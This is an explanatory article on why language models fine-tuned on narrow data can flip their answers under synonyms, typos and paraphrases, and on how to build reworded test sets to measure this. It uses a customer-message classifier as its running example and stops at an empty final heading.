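# How Fine-Tuning on Narrow Data Affects a Language Model's Sensitivity to Synonyms, Typos and Rewording

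## Fine-tuning, narrow data and changes of wording that keep the meaning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on data for a particular task. It turns a general model into one that sorts emails, answers questions about a product or writes database queries, often with no more than a few thousand examples. A fine-tuned model can do well on new examples that resemble its training data and still change its answer when someone swaps a word for a synonym, mistypes a letter or rewords the request. *Sensitivity* is how much a model's answers or scores change when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

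Suppose a company wants to sort its customers' messages automatically. Staff take 5,000 messages sent through the form on the company's website, label each one by purpose (cancel a subscription, change an address, ask for a refund) and fine-tune a language model on them. The resulting classifier files "I want to cancel my subscription" correctly but may fail on "end my subscription" or "cancle my subscription", which a human clerk would easily understand. This common task is called intent classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) describes it as a central component of voice assistants and customer-support agents.

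### From raw text to one task

Before a language model processes a message, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A small change in spelling or capitalization can therefore change the model's input a lot. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, give examples from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. One misspelling of "what" is split into "wa" and "t", and "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD".

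Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens instead). The resulting model can predict text but is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a model, given a quiz question, may well continue with another quiz question, because that is what usually comes next in its training text.

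*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then supplies inputs paired with the outputs that the developer wants. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the usual objective. For an input x and a desired output made of the tokens t₁ to t_N, training adjusts the model's weights to raise

log π(t₁ … t_N | x) = Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

averaged over the dataset, where π is the probability that the model assigns. In the customer-message case the output is only a label, so training makes "cancellation" more probable after each cancellation message. The average runs over those 5,000 messages and no others. If nobody typed "end my subscription" into the form, the objective contains nothing about it, and the model's answer depends on what carries over from similar messages and from pretraining.

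In *reinforcement-learning fine-tuning*, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from ones the developer wrote. A program or a second model scores these answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often apply several fine-tuning stages in sequence, so the *starting checkpoint* (the model just before the fine-tuning under study) may be a raw pretrained model or one that already follows instructions.

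Fine-tuning can update every weight in a model or only a few. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from an AI company, argues that training fewer numbers makes sense because training after pretraining uses smaller datasets and generally has a narrower focus.

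Developers normally divide their data into three sets before training. The model learns from the training set, the developers use the validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop, and they keep the test set for a final measurement. In the example, all three sets come from the same web form. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on such held-out examples in their original wording. *Perturbed accuracy* is accuracy on the same examples after a change of wording that keeps the meaning.

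### What makes a dataset narrow

A narrow dataset covers one task with little variety in wording, format or source. Its vocabulary may be small, and a developer may have generated the examples from a few *templates*, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots to fill. Using a single source can also make the wording repetitive. For example, a web form with a button marked "Cancel my subscription" will lead customers to repeat the word "cancel". A small dataset is less likely to include rarer phrasings, but size alone is a poor guide to variety, since 5,000 messages from one form can contain fewer ways of asking to cancel than 500 gathered from phone calls, emails and chats.

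The nearest real counterpart to the invented company comes from Sengupta and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT on ATIS, a collection of requests about air travel, and separately on SNIPS, a collection of requests to a home assistant. Trained staff then rewrote some of the test requests with synonyms or as paraphrases, and software added misspellings or put everything in capitals. The percentage of requests that each model assigned to the right intent was:

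| Test requests | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 98.5 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| All capitals | 72.2 | 23.3 |

When the staff replaced "flight" with "plane" in an ATIS request, the model changed its answer from the flight intent to the aircraft intent. A change of answer when only the wording differs is a *flip*. Sengupta and colleagues conjecture that the model had overfitted to uniform phrasing. Excluding names, places and other details that vary between requests, ATIS has 430 distinct words and SNIPS has 842, even though ATIS requests are longer on average.

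Misspellings did almost no harm to either model, so "cancle" may cause the company fewer problems than "end". The richer vocabulary of SNIPS gave no protection against capitals, which shows that variety in one respect does not make up for uniformity in another.

### The instruction and the content

The input to a present-day model usually combines an instruction from the developer, such as "Sort this message into one of the following categories", with content from the user. The instruction stays the same until an engineer edits the prompt, while the content changes with every request. A training set often repeats a single instruction thousands of times over fairly varied content, so it can be narrow in one part and not in the other, and a result about one part does not carry over to the other.

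In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trains each model to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single instruction. Choi then changes only the instruction, testing each model on the same queries and passages with a set of paraphrased instructions. *VWEN* (2026), a study of models that paraphrase Vietnamese, includes a similar test, in which instructions absent from training lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by at most 0.06. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) instead keeps the question constant and mechanically alters the texts to be classified.

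### Same meaning, same answer

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and x′ for a reworded version of it. The desired property is:

if x′ means the same as x for the task, then f(x′) = f(x).

When the model writes free text, the equals sign means that the answers are equivalent, even if their wording differs. A rewording meets the condition if the correct answer stays the same for a competent human reader, and it is then called a *meaning-preserving perturbation*.

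Whether a rewording keeps the meaning depends on the task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but changes its correct label. Similarly, the company's classifier should treat "cancel my subscription" and "I'd be grateful if you could cancel my subscription" as the same request, but a model that rates politeness should score them differently.

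Nobody can test every harmless rewording, so testers either sample the kinds that users produce or search for one that causes an error. Here, *adversarial* describes a harmless rewording that was deliberately chosen and causes an error. The usual definition in machine learning involves an attacker, but this one does not require one. Morris and colleagues give an example from a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. The model classed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classed it as positive when "film" was changed to "films". Such an example proves that a failing rewording exists, but does not show how often users will type one. For this reason, Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, treat adversarial changes as worst cases and test everyday noise separately.

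### When the answer ought to change

A model that breaks the rule above is *oversensitive*. The opposite fault is *ignoring the input*, when the meaning changes but the answer doesn't. A classifier that files "please don't cancel my subscription" under cancellation has this fault, and so does a robot that makes the same movement whatever the instruction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both faults by comparison with a human judge. Let O(x) be the correct label for an input x, f(x) the model's answer, and x′ a changed version of x. If the model gets x right, it is oversensitive when f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x), and it ignores the change when f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x).

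In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) give an example of a BERT model, fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, that kept its answer when the question's meaning changed. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98 per cent probability. When "Fort Caroline" was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with 99 per cent probability.

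The same model can be too sensitive to paraphrasing and not sensitive enough to changes of meaning. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested a model that replied to technical-support messages, and scored its replies by how well their technical verbs matched those in the reply to the original message. The score should stay the same when the message is paraphrased and fall when its meaning is reversed. Paraphrases from a neural network cut the score from 5.94 to 4.25, but it was still 6.06 when the main verb was negated and 5.85 when words were replaced with their opposites, such as "install" with "uninstall". None of these edits hurt a different model in the study, built for a two-player matching game. Further tests showed that its performance depended only on the names of the entities in a message.

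A model can be stable without being accurate. A classifier that labels every message "refund" has f(x′) = f(x) for any pair of wordings, so it passes a naive invariance test with no flips. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) reports a similar case from a test in which models complete factual statements phrased in several ways. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was 100 per cent consistent and 23.1 per cent accurate, while BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, was 61.1 per cent consistent and 48.1 per cent accurate. BERT-large does better on a stricter score, which credits a fact only if the model gets it right under every phrasing, with 29.5 per cent against 23.1 for the baseline.

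Another safeguard is to test for both faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pairs an invariance test, which checks that a harmless change leaves the prediction the same, with a directional test, which checks that a meaningful change moves the prediction in a specified way. Both work on unlabelled messages because they only compare two predictions.

Training a model to ignore changes that keep the meaning can also make it ignore changes that alter the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee of 87 per cent accuracy under pixel changes up to a fixed size. They then altered digits by hand, within that size, until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 12 per cent of the altered digits, because the guarantee kept its answers the same even when the digit had changed. This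 result is about images and may not hold for text. When Welbl and colleagues trained reading models to stop ignoring changed questions, the models also coped better with distracting sentences in the passage.

### Three different claims about a fine-tuned model

Someone who calls a fine-tuned model brittle may mean only that it is sensitive to changes in wording. Researchers can show this by comparing its results on original and reworded inputs, as Sengupta and colleagues did with ATIS. This comparison does not show that fine-tuning caused the sensitivity, because general models have the same weakness. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two general instruction-following models, with no narrow tuning for the test, lost between 0.06 and 0.10 in accuracy when the questions were paraphrased.

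The claim that a fine-tuned model is more sensitive than its starting checkpoint is stronger, and it requires running the same test on the model before and after tuning. The tuned model can turn out to be less sensitive. In *Rigel-Ladon*, random edits to 15 per cent of the characters lowered the fine-tuned classifier's score from 92.8 to 77.4 per cent, but the released model it was tuned from fell further, from 73.3 to 50.3. The kind of edit matters too. With lower case and no punctuation, the tuned model lost four of 195 items and the released one gained one, though a gap this small could easily be chance. Low sensitivity in a tuned model also does not show what the tuning changed, as Choi points out. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, offer a more direct way to examine the change. They pick rewordings that leave one model's output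 steady and check whether the output of a second model, such as a fine-tuned version of the first, also stays steady.

The strongest claim is that the narrowness of the data caused the increase. Any fine-tuning changes a model, so testing this claim requires fine-tuning the same checkpoint twice, with equal numbers of examples and equal amounts of training, and changing only how varied the data are. The company could do this by collecting another 5,000 messages from phone, email and chat. Comparing ATIS with SNIPS does not isolate the effect of variety, because the two also differ in subject and number of intents, and the ATIS paraphrases were further from their originals. Sengupta and colleagues came closer by adding altered copies of the ATIS requests to the training data. Copies with synonyms raised accuracy on the synonym test from 76.8 to 90.5 per cent, as expected if uniform wording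 was the problem. But copies with words in capitals, which add no new vocabulary, raised it to 82.3 per cent, so at least some of the improvement may have had another source.

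## Why accuracy on clean validation data does not reveal the problem

Developers usually make a validation set by shuffling their data and setting some of it aside. The company with 5,000 customer messages might train on 4,000 and validate on the other 1,000. Shuffling gives both parts the same vocabulary from the same web form, and the same templates if there are any. It also gives them the same *shortcuts*, which are surface features that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what makes it right. The word "cancel" is a shortcut for cancellation requests, since customers can make the same request without it by writing "end my subscription". If 95 per cent of the cancellation requests in the training data contain "cancel", about 95 per cent of those in the validation data will too, and a model that relies on the word will score well on both.

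A model that has only memorized its 4,000 training messages will do badly on the 1,000 new ones in the validation set. A good validation score therefore shows that the model has learned something that holds across messages from this form, but that could be the meaning of the requests or just the word on the button.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose that each class has a usual keyword, and that 95 per cent of the validation messages contain the keyword for their class. Model A relies on keywords. It is right on 98 per cent of the messages that have one and on 30 per cent of the rest. Model B depends less on particular words and is right on 95 per cent of both. Their overall accuracies are:

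A: 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 30 = 94.6 per cent

B: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 95 = 95.0 per cent

With 1,000 messages, the standard error of each figure is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the models. If the two models make their errors independently, A will score higher on about one validation set in three. The company would need roughly 25,000 validation messages for the gap to be twice its standard error.

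When every keyword is replaced with a synonym, all the messages resemble the 5 per cent that had no keyword for A to use. If the same rates carry over, A's accuracy falls to 30 per cent and B's stays at 95 per cent.

Accuracy on messages that lacked the keyword in the first place may not carry over exactly to ordinary messages with one word changed. The messages without the keyword may be harder in other ways, for example because they are long or mention two problems, in which case A would do better than 30 per cent on the changed messages. A would do worse if the synonym pointed to another class, as "plane" did when it replaced "flight" in the test by Sengupta and colleagues.

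The comparison depends heavily on how often the keyword appears:

| Messages containing the keyword (%) | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| 98 | 96.6 | 95.0 |
| 95 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| 60 | 70.8 | 95.0 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |

Above about 95.6 per cent, A has the higher score. The more uniform the data, the more clean accuracy favours the model that depends on exact words. If a developer generated the messages from a few templates, every message may contain the keyword, in which case A's weakness does not affect the validation score.

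In the original example, the validation set contains some evidence against A. Fifty of the 1,000 messages have no keyword, and A gets about 15 of these right while B gets 47 or 48. Scoring those fifty separately would show the difference, but someone would have to suspect the keyword first, and a real model may rely on a combination of features that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing checkpoints and settings

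The same weakness affects every choice developers base on validation scores. These include which checkpoint to keep, when to end training (*early stopping* ends it once the score no longer improves) and which *hyperparameters* to use, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

If the candidates include models like A and models like B, selecting by clean accuracy is almost random, and with more uniform data it favors A. Trying more settings adds candidates with similar scores but doesn't show which of them tolerate rewording. Early stopping has a further weakness because perturbed accuracy may still be rising or falling after clean accuracy levels off, and the validation curve looks the same in both cases.

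Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on clean validation data may help little even when the test questions are not reworded. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 60 training runs on small sets of mathematics problems. For each run they chose a checkpoint using about 300 validation problems and compared it with the last checkpoint on separate test problems. The checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy scored 0.01 points higher than the last one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The checkpoint chosen by validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct outputs, scored 0.70 points lower than the last one. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions showed the same pattern. Choosing by validation accuracy raised the test score by 0.09 points, and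 choosing by validation loss lowered it by 0.96.

When Chang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on one half of the test items, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. They tested no reworded problems, so the study does not measure how such selection affects accuracy on perturbed problems. But a half-point difference that fails to predict results on new problems of the same kind is a weak reason to expect better results on reworded ones. Developers who care about rewording need to include reworded messages in the set they use to choose a checkpoint.

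### One hundred BERT models with nearly equal scores

Models A and B are invented, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) produced a hundred real models with the same property. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The runs differed only in their random *seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

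In one experiment, 100 models learned natural language inference from the MNLI dataset. Given two sentences, the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All the models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the standard test set, and between 83.8 and 84.7 per cent on a second set from different genres of text.

D'Amour and colleagues then ran *stress tests*, which are sets of inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. In MNLI, a second sentence that follows from the first tends to share many words with it, and a model can use this overlap as a shortcut. One stress test, HANS, contains pairs for which the shortcut fails. For example, "The clerk thanked the judge" has the same words as "The judge thanked the clerk" but does not follow from it. Other tests added spelling errors or meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". On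 most of the stress tests, the accuracies of the 100 models varied much more than on MNLI, where they differed by one point.

Models that ranked higher on MNLI usually did not rank correspondingly higher on the stress tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation with MNLI accuracy was 0.07 for HANS, and between −0.07 and 0.18 for the tests of negation, antonyms, word overlap and numerical reasoning. Spelling errors were a partial exception, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on the two versions of the test. Because all the models scored within one point of each other on MNLI, some of their order there is noise, which pushes these correlations towards zero. The results are therefore little guide to models with very different scores, but developers who have tuned a model carefully often have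 to choose between versions with scores this close.

The same study also measured how much models varied in their use of gender shortcuts. The team fine-tuned BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, then compared their ratings for sentences such as "a doctor is walking", "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". A model that uses a stereotype will rate a profession as closer to "a woman" when more women work in it. On the normal test, the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

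D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model needs the shortcut to get the best held-out score. The invented company can run into either problem. When 95 per cent of messages contain the keyword, A and B score about the same, and the company may get either one, depending on the seed. When 98 per cent contain it, A scores higher, and any procedure that maximizes clean accuracy will tend towards A. The distinction matters in practice because an underspecified procedure can yield a more robust model without reducing clean accuracy.

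A model that does well on one stress test may do badly on another, so a company that has checked misspellings still needs to check synonyms. Across the 100 models, the two spelling tests correlated with each other at 0.8, but their correlations with the antonym tests were between 0.0 and 0.2.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of the pretraining seed by comparing the answers of models fine-tuned on MNLI from 25 pretrained copies of the smaller BERT. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6 per cent of ordinary test items, and two from different pretraining runs agreed on 90.1 per cent. On the HANS items where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3 per cent within a pretraining run and 81.9 per cent between runs. Accuracy on those items varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

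A company that downloads a pretrained model therefore inherits some of this variation, and ordinary validation will not show how much. Fine-tuning again with a new seed can also change how the model handles rewording without changing its clean score, so each new version needs its own test. Both studies used BERT models, which are small by current standards, and a dataset far larger and more varied than 5,000 messages from one form. HANS also consists of new sentence pairs rather than rewordings of old ones. The logic of the comparison still applies to the company's case, but the size of the spread may be quite different.

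### Reworded benchmarks

A benchmark is also a clean test set, with one fixed wording for each question. Several recent studies have paraphrased the questions in well-known benchmarks and compared the results. Most of the models they tested are general ones with no narrow fine-tuning, but the results show how well a score on one wording predicts performance on others.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, along with five paraphrases of each question written by a language model. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better.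 In reWordBench, a similar test for models that score other models' answers, performance also fell.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 between the original and paraphrased scores on every benchmark. The 34 models had average accuracies from 24 to 87 per cent, and a loss of a few points rarely changes the order of models that far apart, so this result does not contradict those for the 100 BERT models. Clean accuracy can separate a strong model from a weak one and still be useless for choosing between two fine-tuned versions that differ by half a point. However, rewording has reversed the order of some agents that carry out household tasks.

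### Flips in both directions

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When the questions are paraphrased, 60 of its right answers become wrong and 60 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy is 80 per cent both times, but for 120 questions, whether the model is right depends on the wording.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics. They kept a paraphrase only if it differed enough from the original and passed two automatic checks that its meaning was the same. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs of originals and paraphrases agreed with the checks 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The models always produced their most probable answer, so random variation between runs would not account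 for the changes.

For each question, the researchers compared the result on the original wording with the most common result across all the wordings. On the mathematics benchmarks an answer is either right or wrong, so the net change and the total number of changes together give the flips in each direction. All figures are percentages of questions:

| Model and benchmark | Right, original wording | Right, most common result | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
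|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.2 | 53.0 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 60.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

GPT-4o's accuracy did not change, yet the result changed for almost one question in ten. The most extreme case came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy in both columns, 16.9 per cent, but a different result on 23.1 per cent of the questions. Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the factual benchmarks count separately.

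Taking the most common result hides part of the variation. Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's result differed between any two wordings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this happened on 47.6 per cent of questions for Qwen3 0.6B and 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. Larger models and models that wrote out long reasoning before answering were more consistent, but their results still varied. The models in the study are a generation or more behind the best current ones, which may well do better.

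Rewording the instruction can have the same effect as rewording the question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four models in several ways and tested them with five to 15 instruction templates per dataset. On average, 54 per cent of the variation between templates on single examples did not appear in the templates' scores over a whole dataset, because the template that worked best for one example was often among the worst for another. The figure was above 70 per cent on two kinds of task but only 15 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which a few templates did badly throughout. A developer who tries several instructions and keeps the one with the best average may therefore leave most of the sensitivity in place.

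When flips cancel out, a new version of the company's classifier has the same accuracy on paraphrased messages as on the originals, but some customers will still find that a request works in one wording and fails in another. To find these cases, the company has to save the classifier's answer to each version of each message and compare the answers pair by pair.

### A fall after paraphrasing does not prove memorization

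Benchmark questions circulate online, often with their answers, so a model may have seen them during pretraining. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looks for signs of this by paraphrasing the questions. If a model relies on a question's familiar wording, its accuracy should fall when the wording changes, even if the answer requires the same knowledge. However, a fall in accuracy can have other causes.

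Model A is a counterexample. It loses about 65 points when synonyms replace the keywords, and it could do so without having memorized any messages. It learned a rule that works on thousands of messages it never saw but fails when the keyword is missing.

Flawed paraphrases may also contribute to the fall in accuracy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* reports that manual inspection found rewordings that added or left out information despite automatic checks. When a rewording changes the question, a model may be right to change its answer. The study did not check whether its questions had appeared in the models' training data, so its results don't show how much of the fall came from memorization.

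If a model had memorized a question's original wording, that version should be the easiest, so memorization is a hard way to explain cases where the model gets the original wrong and a reworded version right. Faghih and colleagues use these cases to argue that memorization cannot be the whole explanation. A model could still have memorized part of a benchmark and be sensitive to wording on the rest.

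A stronger test compares questions a model is likely to have seen with questions it is less likely to have seen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* does this with subjects whose questions are common online and subjects whose questions are less common. Lunardi and colleagues compared benchmarks by age, reasoning that models have had more chance to see older ones. More models did worse on the paraphrases of older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33), rested on six benchmarks and was not statistically significant. They also found that answers to questions from the benchmarks' training sets varied in much the same way as answers to the test questions. This is only slight evidence against memorization as the main cause, because the models may have seen both sets.

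Developers who fine-tune a model can check for memorization more easily because they know exactly which examples it trained on. They can paraphrase 500 training messages and 500 unseen messages from the same form, using the same method for both. If accuracy falls clearly more on the training messages, that would suggest the model had memorized them. Equal falls would suggest a shortcut or a general sensitivity to wording, which adding more varied examples is more likely to fix than removing duplicates.

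### When clean accuracy is informative

Held-out accuracy estimates how often a model will be right on future inputs from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a guarantee about average performance on data like the training data. If customers keep using the same form and writing the same way, model A will be right on about 94.6 per cent of their messages, and average accuracy gives the company little reason to prefer B. The estimate no longer applies if the company changes the label on the button, adds transcripts of phone calls or opens the service to people who write differently.

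Clean accuracy is therefore most useful when the validation messages are similar in source and wording to those the model will classify in use. The company can sample recent messages from every channel the classifier will serve, in realistic proportions, and leave the typing errors in. If only 60 per cent of those messages contain the keyword, A scores 70.8 per cent and B scores 95 per cent, and even 100 labelled messages would usually be enough to detect the difference.

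A random split also makes the validation set too easy when a dataset contains several versions of the same example, because some versions will end up in the training set and others in the validation set. Chang and colleagues avoided this by keeping all versions of a mathematics problem on the same side of the split. The company can do the same with messages built from one template. If it has data from several sources, it can also hold one out, for example by training on the form and emails and validating on chats. The result gives some idea of how the model handles wording it has not seen, although it also reflects differences in subject matter.

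Even a representative validation set yields an average, which can hide failures that fall mainly on a minority of users. When 95 per cent of customers use the keyword, model A mishandles 70 per cent of the messages from the other 5 per cent. The same people may often be affected, since Faghih and colleagues point out that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect. Separate scores for each channel and user group can reveal these failures if each group is large enough. With 50 messages and an accuracy near 30 per cent, the standard error is about 6.5 points, which is small enough to tell A from B but too large to detect a small difference between two similar models.

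## How to make test inputs that change the wording and keep the meaning

To test for sensitivity, the company makes reworded copies of held-out messages with known labels. Staff first list the ways real customers vary their wording, then choose which to imitate and how strongly. They generate the altered messages, check that each one still means the same, and freeze the set before anyone sees a model's results on it. Checking the meaning is the hardest step. Automatic rewriting often changes what a message asks for, and a model that correctly gives a different answer is then marked wrong.

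### Start from what customers write

Staff can begin by taking a few hundred recent messages from every channel and counting how often each departure from the form's usual wording occurs. They will probably find misspellings, missing capitals, abbreviations and indirect requests such as "I won't be needing this any more". The logs may miss some wordings, though, because the button marked "Cancel my subscription" influenced what people wrote. The company can also describe a situation, such as moving abroad and no longer wanting the service, to people who have never seen the form, and ask them to write in about it. The description should avoid the word "cancel", or many of them will copy it.

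In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to general models. They controlled the paraphrases with linguistic rules based on how users write, then checked that each paraphrase was realistic, stayed close to the original meaning and followed the rule. On two benchmarks, these controlled paraphrases exposed systematic weaknesses that unrestricted paraphrasing had hidden.

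A tester also has to choose how strongly to apply each kind of change. For typing errors, the tester usually sets the probability p that the software alters any given character, so a five-letter word stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)⁵. At 1 per cent, about 5 per cent of five-letter words contain an error. At 15 per cent, the rate in one of the *Rigel-Ladon* tests, 56 per cent do, which is far more than most people's typing produces. A tester can find a realistic setting by counting the errors in the company's own messages, then add a higher setting to measure how quickly accuracy falls as errors increase.

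Keeping a separate test set for each kind of change helps staff see which kind lowers accuracy. ALFWorld-Para, a test for agents that carry out household tasks, likewise sorts its paraphrases into categories. Another set that mixes the changes in realistic proportions is better for estimating how often customers will encounter failures.

### Characters, words, sentences and instructions

Every method of altering text produces some faulty test inputs. The examples below are altered versions of the message "Please cancel my subscription from 1 June", except in the last row, which uses the instruction "Choose the category that fits this message".

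| Method | Usable result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slips, swaps, deletions | Please cancle my subscription from 1 June | Please cancel my subscription from 2 June |
| WordNet synonyms | Please call off my subscription from 1 June | Please offset my subscription from 1 June |
| Embedding neighbours | Please terminate my subscription from 1 June | Please suspend my subscription from 1 June |
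| Company glossary | Please cancel my membership from 1 June | Please cancel my account from 1 June |
| Paraphrase by a language model | I don't want to be subscribed after the end of May | I'd like to cancel my subscription in June and get a refund |
| Reworded instruction | Which category does this message belong to? | List every category that fits this message |

Software can imitate typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapping two adjacent letters, or deleting or doubling one. When these edits change the meaning, it is usually because they produce another real word or a different fact. Deleting one letter turns "send my subscription to my new address" into "end my subscription to my new address", and no reader could correct a typo in a date, an amount or an order number. The simplest remedy is to leave digits and names unchanged and to reject any edit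 that produces a dictionary word.

WordNet, a lexical database, groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. The most common mistake when using it to replace words is to pick a synonym for the wrong sense. For example, "cancel" shares one set with "call off" and another with "offset", and a program that ignores context may choose either.

A second source of substitutes is *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. A word's neighbours include its synonyms, but also related words with different meanings and even its opposites, since words like "cancel" and "renew" appear in similar sentences. Embeddings can be adjusted to push opposites apart, but this still leaves near misses like "suspend" close to "cancel".

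A glossary written by support staff avoids most of these errors because they know which terms the company treats as equivalent. For example, if closing an account deletes the customer's data but ending a subscription does not, "account" and "subscription" are not synonyms, even if they are close in general English. But a glossary's coverage is limited because staff tend to list the terms they use themselves, which they may have learned from the same messages that trained the classifier.

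Language models write fluent paraphrases of whole sentences, but they may add a detail, drop one or make a vague request precise. They also tend to turn a hurried complaint into correct, polite prose that no customer would send. A paraphrase can keep the word the classifier depends on, which is harder to notice. If 80 per cent of the paraphrases still contain "cancel", the test will barely challenge a model that relies on that word. Staff should count how often the likely keywords remain and ask the paraphrasing model to avoid them in part of the set.

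A reworded instruction is unsuitable as a test input if it changes the task or the form of the answer. For example, an instruction to list every matching category may produce two labels where the scoring program accepts only one, so the program will mark a sensible answer as wrong. One faulty instruction spoils the result for every message tested with it. A test with four new instructions samples only four phrasings, even if it uses 1,000 messages.

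### Random sampling and worst-case search

Suppose a message has 40 acceptable rewordings and the classifier gets two of them wrong. A tester who picks a rewording at random finds an error 5 per cent of the time, while a tester who tries all 40 always finds an error. If every message were like this, accuracy on reworded messages would be 95 per cent under random sampling and zero under exhaustive search. Both figures would be correct, but only the first estimates how often customers will meet an error, provided the sample reflects how they write.

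Worst-case search is useful when someone, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter, has a reason to look for wording that makes the model fail. It can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to test. But its results depend on how many candidates it tries and how loosely it defines a synonym.

The way a test chooses which words to replace can greatly change the result. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It cut a BERT model's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When the program replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent. Even that drop is probably larger than ordinary rewording would cause, because the program still picked the most damaging substitute for each word.

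A test set found by searching against one model is also unfair for comparing that model with others, because it consists of texts that the first model gets wrong. When Jin and colleagues gave such texts to other models, those models correctly classified 75 to 90 per cent of the long film reviews and 49 to 68 per cent of the sentence pairs from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. To compare two models, a tester should either use one set built without reference to either model or run the same search separately on each.

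### A word-substitution search, step by step

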